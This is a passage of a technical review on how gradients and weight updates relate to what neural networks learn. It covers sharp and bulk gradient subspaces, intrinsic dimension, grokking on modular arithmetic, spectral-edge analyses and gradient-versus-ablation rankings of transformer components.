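At x = 0.3 and y = 10, with a noise standard deviation of 30 in both directions, the learning rate limit is 0.01 for x and 0.2 for y. At a learning rate of 0.015, between the two limits, a step along x alone raises the expected loss by 6.75 and a step along y alone lowers it by 1.39, even though x has 90% of the gradient's energy. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range of learning rates exists at almost any level of alignment, provided the sharp directions are much sharper than the rest.

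They also derive how the alignment changes over time. Low alignment falls if the learning rate is below a critical value and rises if it is above. Nearly complete alignment falls at any learning rate. With a constant learning rate and a distant starting point, alignment therefore drops at first and later settles at a high level. Their proofs assume that the sharp directions remain a fixed fraction of all directions as the problem grows, which doesn't match a network with ten sharp directions and many thousands of weights. The mechanism is convincing, but the precise thresholds may not apply to such a network.

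### What the sharp directions contribute

Removing the dominant part of each update from the start might speed up training if that part contributes little to learning. Zakarin and Singh (2025) tested this in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. They ran Bulk-SGD from the first step on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the learning rate and the number of sharp directions removed. At a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network reached between 37.6% and 39.6% test accuracy with Bulk-SGD, compared with 39.7% with ordinary SGD. At 0.1, Bulk-SGD's results varied widely: the best run reached 41.1%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary SGD, but the worst reached only 19.9%, and some runs diverged.

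The problem with Bulk-SGD was that sharpness and gradients kept growing, whereas under ordinary SGD the sharpness grew for a while and then levelled off. Song and colleagues had found that sharpness fell under Dom-SGD. Moving along the sharp directions therefore seems to keep curvature down, even when it does little to lower the loss directly. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Bulk-SGD after 6,000 steps of ordinary SGD and raised the learning rate, the loss at first fell faster than under SGD at the same learning rate, but then became unstable.

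The sharp directions also helped at the beginning. Dom-SGD started at step 30 continued to make progress until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower early on. Zakarin and Singh tried different step sizes for the dominant and bulk parts of the gradient. Later on, larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracies came from runs that gave relatively more weight to the dominant part. Song and colleagues' description of the alignment as "spurious" is therefore fair for progress on the training loss, but it doesn't mean that training can safely omit the dominant part.

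Common optimisers already put more of each update into the flatter directions than plain gradient descent does. With momentum, steps that alternate in sign along steep directions largely cancel, while steps along flatter directions add up. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is how far the update moves along the gradient there, relative to the gradient's size. On their transformer, this rate was 0.01 in both subspaces for plain gradient descent. For Adam with momentum, it averaged 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.66 in the bulk. Adam's updates were much less aligned with the dominant subspace than SGD's, but restricting Adam's updates to that subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

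### Two subspaces called "bulk"

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, report what looks like the opposite result, although the subspace they call the bulk does not come from the Hessian. The network could not learn when they confined training to the bulk, but it learned essentially as well as normal when they confined training to the remaining directions.

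A whole training run can be treated as a function that turns initial weights into final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, so it describes how a small change to the initial weights affects the final weights. Each singular value of this matrix measures how much training scales a change in the corresponding direction. A value near 1 means the change keeps its size, a value below 1 means it shrinks, and a value above 1 means it grows.

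For a network with 4,810 weights that classified small images of digits, about 3,000 of this matrix's singular values were extremely close to 1. In those directions, which the paper calls the bulk, changes to the initial weights passed through training almost untouched. About 500 singular values were above 1, and the paper calls their directions the chaotic subspace. About 750 were below 1, and it calls their directions the stable subspace.

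A third weight makes the difference in definitions clear. Add to the earlier example a weight z that has no effect on the loss, and run gradient descent in tiny steps for a total time of 5. A change to the starting value of a weight with curvature λ then shrinks by a factor of e^(−5λ):

| Weight | Curvature | Part of an initial change that survives | Hessian-based label | Jacobian-based label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
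| x | 100 | almost none | dominant | stable |
| y | 1 | 0.7% | bulk | stable |
| z | 0 | all of it | bulk | bulk |

Song and colleagues include y in their bulk, and Bulk-SGD makes most of its progress in this example along y. Belrose and Scherlis use a bulk that excludes y and contains only directions like z, along which the loss cannot be reduced. The two experiments are therefore compatible, although the correspondence is looser in a real network, where the Hessian changes during training and some directions are chaotic.

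Belrose and Scherlis could train effectively with about 300 stable directions, or with about 1,000 directions from the chaotic end. Starting from the bulk end, they needed around 4,000, many of which were outside the bulk itself.

They also shifted the trained network's weights along bulk directions. This had almost no effect on its predictions for held-out digits, but did change its output on white noise and on digits with inverted colours. The bulk was similar across random starting points and even when they shuffled the labels, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the images with noise. The directions in which training barely changes the weights therefore depend mainly on the inputs, much like the data-driven gradient directions that Sonthalia and colleagues describe.

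### Training in random directions

The success of 300 stable directions would be more telling if random directions did much worse. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, show how far random directions can go. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a random matrix with one row per weight and d columns, and z holds d adjustable numbers that start at zero. Training changes only z. Unlike the random directions in Xu's transformer experiment, P stays the same throughout the run, so the weights can never leave a d-dimensional subspace.

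The method measures how many independent requirements a task places on the weights. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a requirement. A random subspace through the starting point contains a solution once it has 10 dimensions, because ten adjustable numbers are enough to meet ten requirements. The smallest number of dimensions that suffices, here 10, is the task's intrinsic dimension.

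For neural networks, the intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the restricted network reaches 90% of the performance of a fully trained one. A fully connected MNIST classifier with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions, or 0.4% of the number of weights. LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights, needed about 290. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension differed by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same task. The 90% threshold is lenient. The dimension needed to match the full network exactly varied widely and could be nearly as large as the number of weights.

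In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to solve differential equations took longer to train when restricted to a random 10-dimensional subspace of the full weight space, but they reached the same final loss as without the restriction.

So a network can often learn in a small subspace that nobody selected for its relevance. Dom-SGD's failure shows that training can stall even in a subspace that holds most of the gradient. It doesn't show that sharp directions are worse than random ones, because ten random directions would also be far too few for the MNIST classifier. A similarly small number of directions is sometimes enough. Song and colleagues cite work by Tao Li and others, who trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path of the weights in earlier training,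 so they already contained information about where a solution lay. In the two-weight example, that path would run mostly along y.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1. The paper proves that this number stays the same under any invertible linear change of the weights, including shuffling them, so it can't identify which weights matter. Under this strict definition, any bounded set of solutions gets the maximum possible value, however large the set is, so in practice researchers need a tolerance, such as the 90% threshold.

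### Narrowing the signal from a language model's output layer

A test from August 2026 removes directions from the gradient at one point inside a language model. The model's output layer multiplies an internal vector h, with D entries, by a matrix W to produce a score for each of the V words or word pieces in its vocabulary. During training, the error on these scores is multiplied by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, before it reaches the rest of the network. V is usually much larger than D, so most of the error vector can lie in directions that Wᵀ maps to zero. Godey and Artzi reported in *Lost in Backpropagation* that 95 to 99% of the vector's length is often lost this way, and argued that this harms training. Part of their evidence was that models with a lower-rank output matrix trained worse.

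Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that a lower-rank output matrix also limits the predictions the model can make. To separate the two effects, Murugan left the predictions and the output layer's own update unchanged, and sent the error back through a low-rank copy of W that kept only its strongest singular directions. Rescaling restored the signal's usual size, so that a weaker signal could not explain the result. In a small model with D = 32 that predicted text one byte at a time, the average increases in validation loss over five runs were:

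| Rank kept | Backward signal only | Output matrix itself |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |

The baseline loss was 2.253. Removing the weaker directions from the signal made learning worse, so the strongest directions alone were not enough. But lowering the rank of the output matrix did more damage in every comparison, and much of that damage cannot come from the narrower backward signal.

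In a larger model with 2.26 million weights, halving the rank of the backward signal raised the loss by 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.100). The interval included zero when Murugan left out the run used to choose the learning rate, so the effect is less certain at this size. Models with billions of weights may behave differently. The main comparison also lacks runs that remove the strongest directions or random ones, so it can't show which directions matter more for learning.

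The part of the error that Wᵀ maps to zero also helps train W, because the gradient for W is the full error vector times hᵀ. When Murugan removed this part from W's update in the byte-level model, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any of the low-rank tests. Across 894 saved points from 37 experimental conditions, the fraction of the gradient's length that passed through the output layer did not reliably predict how well training went.

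### Learning a solution and using it

Restricted training shows whether the permitted directions are enough to reach a good solution from a given starting point, with a given optimiser and amount of training. But the network still computes with all its weights, including any that cannot change. Training in a 750-dimensional random subspace, for example, adjusts 750 coordinates that together determine the changes to nearly 200,000 weights, and the finished classifier uses all of those weights.

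Successful training with part of the gradient removed reveals little about which weights a model depends on when all of them are trained together. One group from the toy problem of Li and colleagues shows this. If the group has 100 weights that start at zero and must sum to 1, training only the first weight solves the task, and so does training only the second. But when all 100 train together, gradient descent sets each to 0.01, so deleting the first lowers the sum by just 1%.

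A direction can also contribute little to progress in training but matter greatly to the trained network. Once x and y have both reached 0 in the two-weight example, shifting x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same shift in y raises it by 0.005. Sharp directions are by definition the ones in which small changes to the weights raise the loss most, so Dom-SGD can stall in the directions to which the finished network is most sensitive.

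Undoing the training of one weight at a time gives yet another answer. Resetting either x or y from the solution at (0, 0) to its starting value in (1, 10) raises the loss by 50, so the two weights matter equally by this test. The first gradient had 99% of its energy in x, while the total weight change, (−1, −10), has 99% of its energy in y.

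## Small transformers whose solutions are known

The forum post about a small digit classifier looked for mechanisms directly in the gradients. Its author saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 training steps, combined the gradients into one matrix and looked for its singular directions. The full matrix crashed the author's computer, so each analysis used a random sample of steps. With 400 steps, an average of 92.5 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. A matrix of 400 gradients has at most 400 non-zero singular values, so 23% is a fairer figure than the author's 4.6%, which divides by all 2,000 training steps. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. About 200 singular values exceeded 5% of the largest, and about 40 exceeded 15%.

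One commenter pointed out that gradients shrink during training, which could by itself make the singular values fall off quickly. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps is orthogonal to all the others, and that step n has length 1/n. The singular values are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and only ten of them are at least a tenth of the largest. The cut-off would pick out the directions of the first ten steps as important only because those steps were the longest.

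Another commenter doubted that anyone could interpret such directions, and described a similar experiment on a network that Neel Nanda had trained to add numbers. In 400 snapshots of its weights, only five singular values passed the same cut-off. The leading direction seemed to hold memorised answers, and subtracting it from the weights made the network generalise better. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers understood the network well enough to read trigonometric formulas off its weights.

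### Grokking and modular addition

Addition modulo 97 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 95 + 5 gives 3. There are 9,409 input pairs. A small transformer trained on half of them can memorise those answers within a few hundred steps while failing on the other half. Much later, often around step 3,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

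Weight decay strongly affects the delay. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), runs with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps, while runs without it overfitted for a long time and then generalised slowly. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the boundary between memorising and grokking with 1,890 small transformers, trained by plain gradient descent on addition modulo 23. Over part of the range, the learning rate at the boundary was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay, so the boundary lay at a roughly constant product of the two. This product is the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step.

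Modular addition is a good test bed because Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how such networks solve it. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/97, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. It then combines the angles for a and b with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and gives each possible answer c a score close to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97). This score is highest when c is the correct remainder. With a single frequency, some wrong answer always comes very close, with a score of cos(2π/97), or 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, whose near misses fall on different wrong answers.

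A researcher can therefore check a candidate direction against a known mechanism. If the direction is part of the addition algorithm, changing the weights along it should have an effect that varies across inputs at one of the network's frequencies.

### One direction for most of the path

Xu has studied leading directions in a series of single-author preprints from 2026, mostly on networks with fewer than 300,000 weights. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites six of them, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

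*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) begins with the path the weights take through training. Xu saved each attention matrix every 100 steps, subtracted its initial value and applied principal component analysis (a singular value decomposition of the centred data). In the runs that grokked, the first component accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance.

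A long random walk in very many dimensions has about 61% of its variance in the first principal component, because each position includes all the steps before it, so a high share in a training run is less striking than it sounds. Xu found that the runs were 5 to 20 standard deviations above random walks. The excess is therefore real, but it is perhaps 7 to 22 percentage points. Runs without weight decay, which memorised and did not grok, also had fairly high shares.

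*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar analysis to a language model with 51 million weights, trained on simple stories and an artificial recall task. One direction accounted for about 80% of the squared distance from the initial weights. The optimiser's accumulated updates were partly aligned with this direction, but gradients from single batches were no more aligned with it than random vectors.

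The model's performance on the recall task rose and fell during training. Between a peak and the next trough, only 4 to 10% of the squared weight difference lay along the leading direction. Under plain SGD, the weights followed an almost perfectly one-dimensional path, but the model barely learned, with a validation loss of 8.1 compared with 1.6 under AdamW.

### The gap that separates runs

Xu's main tool is a rolling window of recent weight changes. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), each window holds 20 consecutive changes to the attention weights, arranged in a matrix with one row per change and one column for each of the 131,072 weights. Xu computes the matrix's singular values and looks for a gap between a few strong directions and the rest. Xu calls this gap the spectral edge.

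The gap between the second and third squared singular values fell in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 15 to about 110. It fell comparably in only 1 of 24 control runs. Half of the controls used the same four tasks without weight decay, and the other half used two harder formulas on which the network never generalised. One Xu paper attributes the exception to a run on one of the harder formulas, while another attributes what appears to be the same event, at step 41,700, to a run without weight decay.

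Most of these controls differ from the grokking runs in their weight decay, which is part of every update. The closest comparison is the harder formulas trained with weight decay, where the gap fell in 1 of 6 runs. That still separates the groups well, but a falling gap need not mean that the updates are becoming more concentrated, because the gap is a difference between squared lengths and also falls when all updates become smaller. If every update shrank by a factor of 6.3 without changing direction, the gap would shrink by a factor of 40, the average in Xu's grokking runs.

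A ratio between neighbouring singular values avoids this problem, and it gave the opposite result. In windows of ten updates, the ratio at the main gap averaged 1.4 before grokking and 2.8 in matched runs without weight decay, so updates were more concentrated in the networks that had not learned the general algorithm. Xu suggests that memorisation repeatedly pushes the weights in similar directions, while learning the algorithm spreads the updates out.

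The leading directions also depend on choices outside the task. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), the same 51-million-weight model had two dominant directions under the AdamW optimiser and one under Muon. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026), the relationship between the gap and the validation loss reversed when the window length changed.

### Frequencies in the leading directions

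To find out what the leading directions do, Xu moved the attention weights slightly along each one and measured how much the network's internal vector changed for every input pair. Xu then averaged the changes over pairs whose sums have the same remainder, and used a Fourier transform to split the resulting pattern into frequencies. Xu reports the share of the pattern's power at the strongest frequency, which would be 2.1% if the power were spread evenly.

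For addition, the three leading directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, with shares of 33%, 16% and 40%. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. The structure in multiplication appeared only when Xu grouped the input pairs by the sum of these exponents. All three leading directions then peaked at frequency 29, and the first one's share rose from 5% to 32%.

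This is the best evidence in the series that leading directions are related to the learned algorithm. But an even spread is a weak baseline, because almost any disturbance to a network that computes with a few frequencies might show those frequencies. Weaker directions from the same window are a better comparison. For addition, the fourth direction had a share of 18%, more than the second, and the fifth also peaked at frequency 26. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones. For a² + b², none of five ways of grouping the inputs gave a dominant frequency.

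The directions didn't pick out components either. They were spread across all eight attention heads. Xu also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal vectors into a larger set of features, and checked which features each leading direction affected most. Pairs of leading directions shared no more of these features than pairs of random directions. Xu concludes that the leading directions describe changes to the function the network computes rather than particular parts of the network. So even where the directions succeed, they don't identify specific units or heads, which the hypothesis predicts they would.

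### Directions from updates and from gradients

In April 2026, Xu asked whether the optimiser had been obscuring the relevant directions. Xu built two rolling windows from the same training runs. One contained the changes in the attention weights between saved checkpoints, as before. The other contained gradients computed at those checkpoints on a fixed batch of 512 examples. Using these gradients removes the effects of momentum, adaptive scaling and weight decay. Xu took the three leading directions from each window.

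The test measures changes in centroids, which come from a hypothesis by Walker and colleagues about how networks represent features. In Xu's simplified version, a centroid is the derivative of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input, so it shows which small changes to the input would raise that score. Xu moved the attention weights slightly along a direction, measured the squared change in the centroids of 1,024 input pairs, and divided it by the median result for 20 random directions to get a coupling ratio. Because the changes are squared, a ratio of 100 means the centroids moved about ten times as far as they did for a typical random direction.

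| Task, modulo 97 | Peak ratio, update directions | Peak ratio, gradient directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9.0 | 220 |
| a − b | 3.5 | 191 |
| a × b | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |

The update figures come from one run per task, while the gradient figures are averages over three runs, whose individual ratios ranged from about 100 to 330. The ratios for update directions also fell back after grokking, while those for gradient directions stayed high.

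Xu calls the highest of these single-task ratios "near-tautologically large", and a network with two weights shows how the shared derivatives cause this. Let the score be s = uvx, where x is the input and u and v are the weights. The score's sensitivity to the input is uv, which changes fastest when the weights move in the direction (v, u). The gradient of the loss is ex(v, u), where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, so it lies along the same line. A step along the gradient therefore changes the sensitivity as much as any step of that length can, whether or not the network has learned anything.

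Xu's other measurements fit this explanation. For addition, the ratio reached 648 for the gradient at a single checkpoint, but was only 212 and 140 when gradients were combined over windows of 20 and 40 checkpoints. The gradient already had a ratio of 20 before training, which cannot reflect learned features. The later rise to more than 600 might reflect them, but the test can't separate the effect of learning from that of the shared derivatives.

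### When several tasks pull on the same weights

Xu gives more emphasis to a network trained on all four tasks together, with a shared transformer and a separate output layer for each. The update directions had ratios between 0.1 and 0.9, so they affected the centroids less than random directions did. When Xu computed a separate gradient for each task, the ratios rose to between 20 and 45 by the end of training, though the ratio for multiplication was lower at times.

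The proposed explanation is that gradients from different tasks cancel, whereas in Song and colleagues' two-weight case the cancellation is between training examples. If two tasks pull a weight equally hard in opposite directions, a researcher who looks only at the combined updates would miss that weight but would find it by splitting the gradient by task.

Cancellation is plausible, but the experiment compares combined updates after AdamW, which give the low ratios, with separate gradients before AdamW, which give the high ones. AdamW may therefore account for some of the difference. Measuring the ratios on a window of combined gradients would show how much is due to cancellation. Each task's gradient also shares derivatives with that task's centroids, so the near-tautology applies here too. The advice to examine tasks separately is still sensible.

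### Restricting training to three directions

A high coupling ratio doesn't show that learning depends on a direction. Xu tested whether it does more directly by keeping only three leading or three random directions for the attention weights in some runs, and removing three such directions in others. In one version Xu changed the gradient before AdamW processed it, and in the other the finished update. The table gives the average step, over three runs, at which test accuracy reached 98%.

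| Treatment of the attention weights | Addition, gradient changed | Addition, update changed | Multiplication, update changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3,358 | 3,342 | 3,208 |
| Remove three leading directions | 3,300 | 2,758 | 2,942 |
| Remove three random directions | 3,358 | 3,417 | 3,208 |
| Keep only three leading directions | 1,525 | 1,683 | 1,692 |
| Keep only three random directions | 1,425 | 1,467 | 1,567 |

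Removing the leading directions did not prevent grokking in any version of the experiment. Removing them from the update seemed to speed up grokking on addition, but removing them from the gradient did not. Xu attributes the apparent speedup to information left in AdamW's running averages. Keeping only three directions of the gradient, whether selected or random, made grokking about 2.2 to 2.4 times as fast, so Xu concludes that the speedup depends on how many directions are kept, not which ones.

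A simpler possible explanation for the faster grokking with random directions is that the restriction effectively froze the attention weights. Three random directions out of 131,072 contain on average 0.002% of an update's squared length, so each restricted update is only about 0.5% as long as normal. Because the directions change at every step, these small movements partly cancel, and over nearly 1,500 steps they add up to roughly a fifth of one ordinary update. The attention weights therefore stayed almost exactly at their random initial values, while the embeddings and feed-forward layers trained normally. A run with attention fully frozen would test this explanation, but Xu does not report one.

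In the gradient version, updates can still leave the three chosen directions, because AdamW rescales each weight's step separately and mixes in gradients from earlier steps. Neither version therefore shows that three directions of attention updates are what the network needs.

An earlier experiment by Xu seems to contradict the speed-up. After step 500, Xu restricted the gradient to 16 directions, the leading ones from a previous run or random ones, and no run grokked. But this restriction covered all the network's weights and kept the same 16 directions throughout, so the embeddings and feed-forward layers could not train freely either.

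Milder versions of that experiment kept the 16 leading directions at full strength and weakened the rest of the gradient. With the rest at a quarter of its strength, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later. Xu takes this as evidence that grokking needs the leading directions, but the experiment never weakened them. The delay suggests that the other directions matter. Similarly, training stalled when Song and colleagues kept only the sharpest directions. Keeping 16 random directions at full strength instead, as a control, had no effect at these strengths. This was predictable because 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest makes the whole gradient smaller, which AdamW's adaptive scaling largely reverses.

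### A good indicator that learning can do without

A gradient can show which weights a network is most sensitive to, even if the network could learn the task without changing them. Suppose a network's output is (3a + b)x, where a is an attention weight and b is a weight elsewhere. Both start at 0, and the target is 3x. The gradient is proportional to (3, 1), so a accounts for 90% of its energy (squared norm). Ordinary training ends near a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, where a contributes 2.7 of the required 3. But if a is frozen at 0, b grows to 3 and the network still learns the task.

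In this example, the gradient correctly identifies the weight with the most influence on the output, and that weight also accounts for most of the output after ordinary training. The network can still learn without it. Xu's removal experiment shows that grokking doesn't need the selected attention directions, but it can't show whether an ordinarily trained network relies on them. Testing that requires deleting them from the trained network.

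*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports such a test on two other tasks: tracking the nesting depth of brackets and translating commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Xu removed the two leading update directions from the attention weights of trained networks. Accuracy fell by 26 to 62 percentage points on the bracket task and by 49 points on the command task. Removing two random directions had no measurable effect. Yet moving the weights a short way along the leading direction barely changed the bracket network's output. According to Xu, the network depends on the direction's orientation but not on the weights' position along it.

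Weight decay offers a more ordinary explanation. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the update energy along the leading direction on the bracket task and 89% on the command task. At grokking, these shares fell to 5% and 0.2%, and weight decay supplied the rest. Weight decay moves the weights straight towards zero, so a direction it dominates is probably nearly parallel to the weight vector. For example, if the attention weights are (3, 4), a weight-decay step is proportional to (−3, −4). Moving the weights 1% outward along that line, to (3.03, 4.04), barely changes the network, but deleting the direction gives (0, 0), which removes all of attention's learned weights.

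Xu argues that the size of the deletion cannot explain the result, but the random control matched only the number of dimensions deleted, not how much of the weights' squared length was removed. Two random directions in a space of 100,000 weights contain on average 0.002% of that squared length, while the two leading directions may contain a large part of it.

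## Components with large gradients, tested by ablation

Methods for pruning networks and finding circuits in them often rank components by gradient size, on the assumption that components with large gradients are important. Ye tested this assumption on small transformers by ablating each component in turn.

Each transformer had 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its four layers. It learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers. Ye then tested it on longer lists, at a length between 8 and 11 numbers where it got roughly 20 to 75% of the lists entirely right. This left room for an ablation to lower its accuracy.

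For the gradient ranking, Ye computed the norm of the loss gradient for the weights that shape each component's output (for a head, its value and output matrices). Ye divided this by the square root of the number of weights so that small and large components could be compared. The score is an average over 50 batches of the longer lists, so it measures gradients in a finished model on unfamiliar inputs, not the gradients that trained it.

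On reversal, the gradient ranking agreed well with the ranking by causal importance. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 over nine models. On sorting, it averaged only 0.27 over ten models. These figures are for mean ablation. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

Correlations for individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64, and Ye describes the gradient in the model with the lowest correlation as inversely predictive. But correlations between random orderings of 20 items have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so values as low as −0.18 often occur by chance. The average of 0.27 is more reliable and indicates a weak positive relationship.

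### Depth accounts for much of the mismatch

Ye gives names to the components on which the rankings disagree most. A "gradient bloat" ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by causal importance, and a "hidden hero" at least six places lower. Across the ten sorting models, which had 40 heads in each layer, the heads divided up as follows:

| Layer | Average gradient size | Bloats | Heroes |
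|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

Heads in layer 3 had less than a third of the gradient of heads in layer 1, so they tended to rank low regardless of what they computed. Ye suggests that early layers extract broad features while late layers make the comparisons needed for sorting. Ranking each head only against others in its own layer would show whether the gradient contains any information beyond depth, but Ye does not report this.

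Ye also argues that particular heads have stable roles, because head 3 of layer 3 was a hero in seven of the ten models. This is weak evidence, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training and a head's number therefore has no meaning. Layer 3 had seventeen heroes across its four heads, or about four each, so one head with seven is not very surprising. Two heads in layer 1 were bloats in six models each, but the average head in that layer was a bloat in more than five.

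### Removing several components at once

Ablating components in pairs gave different results. On reversal, removing the two most extreme heroes lowered accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, while removing the two most extreme bloats lowered it by 10.1. On sorting, where the gradient ranking had done badly, removing the high-gradient bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the heroes. The results varied widely between models.

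Ye's explanation is redundancy among the heads. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is above 0.5. The margin is the total minus 0.5, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), a standard loss for yes-or-no questions.

| Heads deleted | Margin | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | right | 0.20 |
| Either one | 0.5 | right | 0.47 |
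| Both | −0.5 | wrong | 0.97 |

Deleting either head alone leaves accuracy unchanged, and deleting both reduces it to zero. Both heads have the same nonzero gradient, because a small change to either one shifts the margin by the same amount. Ranking components by gradient would therefore put both heads above a component that contributes nothing, but ranking them by how much accuracy drops when each is deleted alone would not.

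The loss column shows that part of this effect comes from measuring accuracy rather than loss. Deleting one head raises the loss by 0.27, and deleting both raises it by 0.77, only 1.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Each head contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, and accuracy changes only when the total crosses the threshold. A large joint drop in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that components compensate for one another.

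Redundancy can also make gradients too small. If the next layer caps the sum of the two heads' outputs at 1, small changes to either output have no effect while the sum is 2. Both gradients are then zero, even though deleting both heads removes the signal entirely.

Ye's estimate of the effect size also needs correcting. Ablating the sorting bloats together causes a loss of 43.8 points, compared with an average of 3.1 when each is ablated alone, and Ye reports this ratio as a 14-fold excess. But if the components acted independently, the joint loss would equal the sum of the individual losses, so it should be compared with that sum rather than with the average.

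Ye does not state how many components the joint ablation removed. The table of layers lists 35 bloats across ten models, or an average of 3.5 per model, without counting any feed-forward blocks. At 3.1 points each, the individual losses add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is roughly four times their sum. The earlier test on pairs gives about the same ratio, with a joint loss of 25.4 points and individual losses that add up to about 6.2.

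A fourfold excess is still substantial, but the selection of components contributes to it. A component counts as a bloat only if its individual effect ranks low, which partly guarantees a small average for single ablations. Ye also reports no joint ablation of randomly chosen heads, which might also do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points. In two models, accuracy fell to zero, which may hide a larger effect. In another, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points each and the joint ablation lowered it by only 14, less than the sum for two components.

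### Where gradients and ablation agree

In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient at the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 on four collections of text. The first layer had the largest gradient every time. They then removed the attention layers one at a time. Removing the first layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, far more than removing any later one.

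This is compatible with Ye's results. Removing a whole attention layer removes all its heads, so heads in that layer cannot compensate for one another. Similarly, removing Ye's early, high-gradient heads one at a time had little effect, but removing them in groups did a lot of damage. Gradients may therefore be a better guide to the importance of groups of components than of single ones.

Kim and colleagues then built a model that uses the first attention output more directly. In each later block of a standard transformer, the feed-forward part receives the output of that block's own attention layer. In their model, it instead receives the first layer's attention output, together with the signal accumulated from earlier blocks. This model had lower perplexity than the standard one, which suggests that the first attention output is useful to later layers.

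The first layer's position in the network could still explain much of the agreement between gradient size and ablation effect. Every later block receives the first layer's output, so a small change to that output can affect the loss through many paths, and removing the layer disturbs all those blocks. Both measures would then be large for the first layer, whatever it computes. Agreement about one layer also doesn't show that gradients rank the other layers correctly.

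The forum post that used the 1,000 largest weight changes at each step to link neurons to words reports a case of agreement on a much smaller scale. One neuron in the last layer changed sharply on examples containing "war" or one of a few other words, such as "church" and "storm".

The researchers then deleted that neuron. Of the 232 places where the model predicted "war" before or after the deletion, the prediction changed in 130 (56%). In the examples they printed, the model predicted "war" only after the deletion, so the neuron seems to suppress the word. The training record added information here, because the neuron's activity on "war" was not unusual and the researchers could not have found it from activations alone.

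The match between the weight changes and the effects of deletion was not very specific. The deletion changed a similar share of predictions for "film" (42 of 74), a word that had not stood out in the weight changes. Deleting another neuron, whose weight changes suggested that it dealt with sports, affected only 18 of 130 predictions involving "season". Deleting one neuron in an early layer affected predictions of 330 different words, only eight of which had stood out in its weight changes.

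### Ablations that remove the wrong thing

A comparison between gradients and ablations can also fail because the ablation is implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for deleting attention heads. An attention layer computes a separate output for each head, then mixes these outputs with a matrix called the output projection. The code set part of the layer's output to zero after the mixing.

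To delete a head correctly, its output must be set to zero before the projection mixes it with the outputs of other heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers a and b, and the projection turns them into two channels, a + b and a − b. Setting a to zero before the projection deletes the first head and gives b and −b. Setting the first channel to zero after the projection gives 0 and a − b, which removes neither head because both still affect the second channel.

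Huang compared the faulty and corrected deletion methods on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the test task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to continue with the fourth. Across all the heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the correlation was 0.001.

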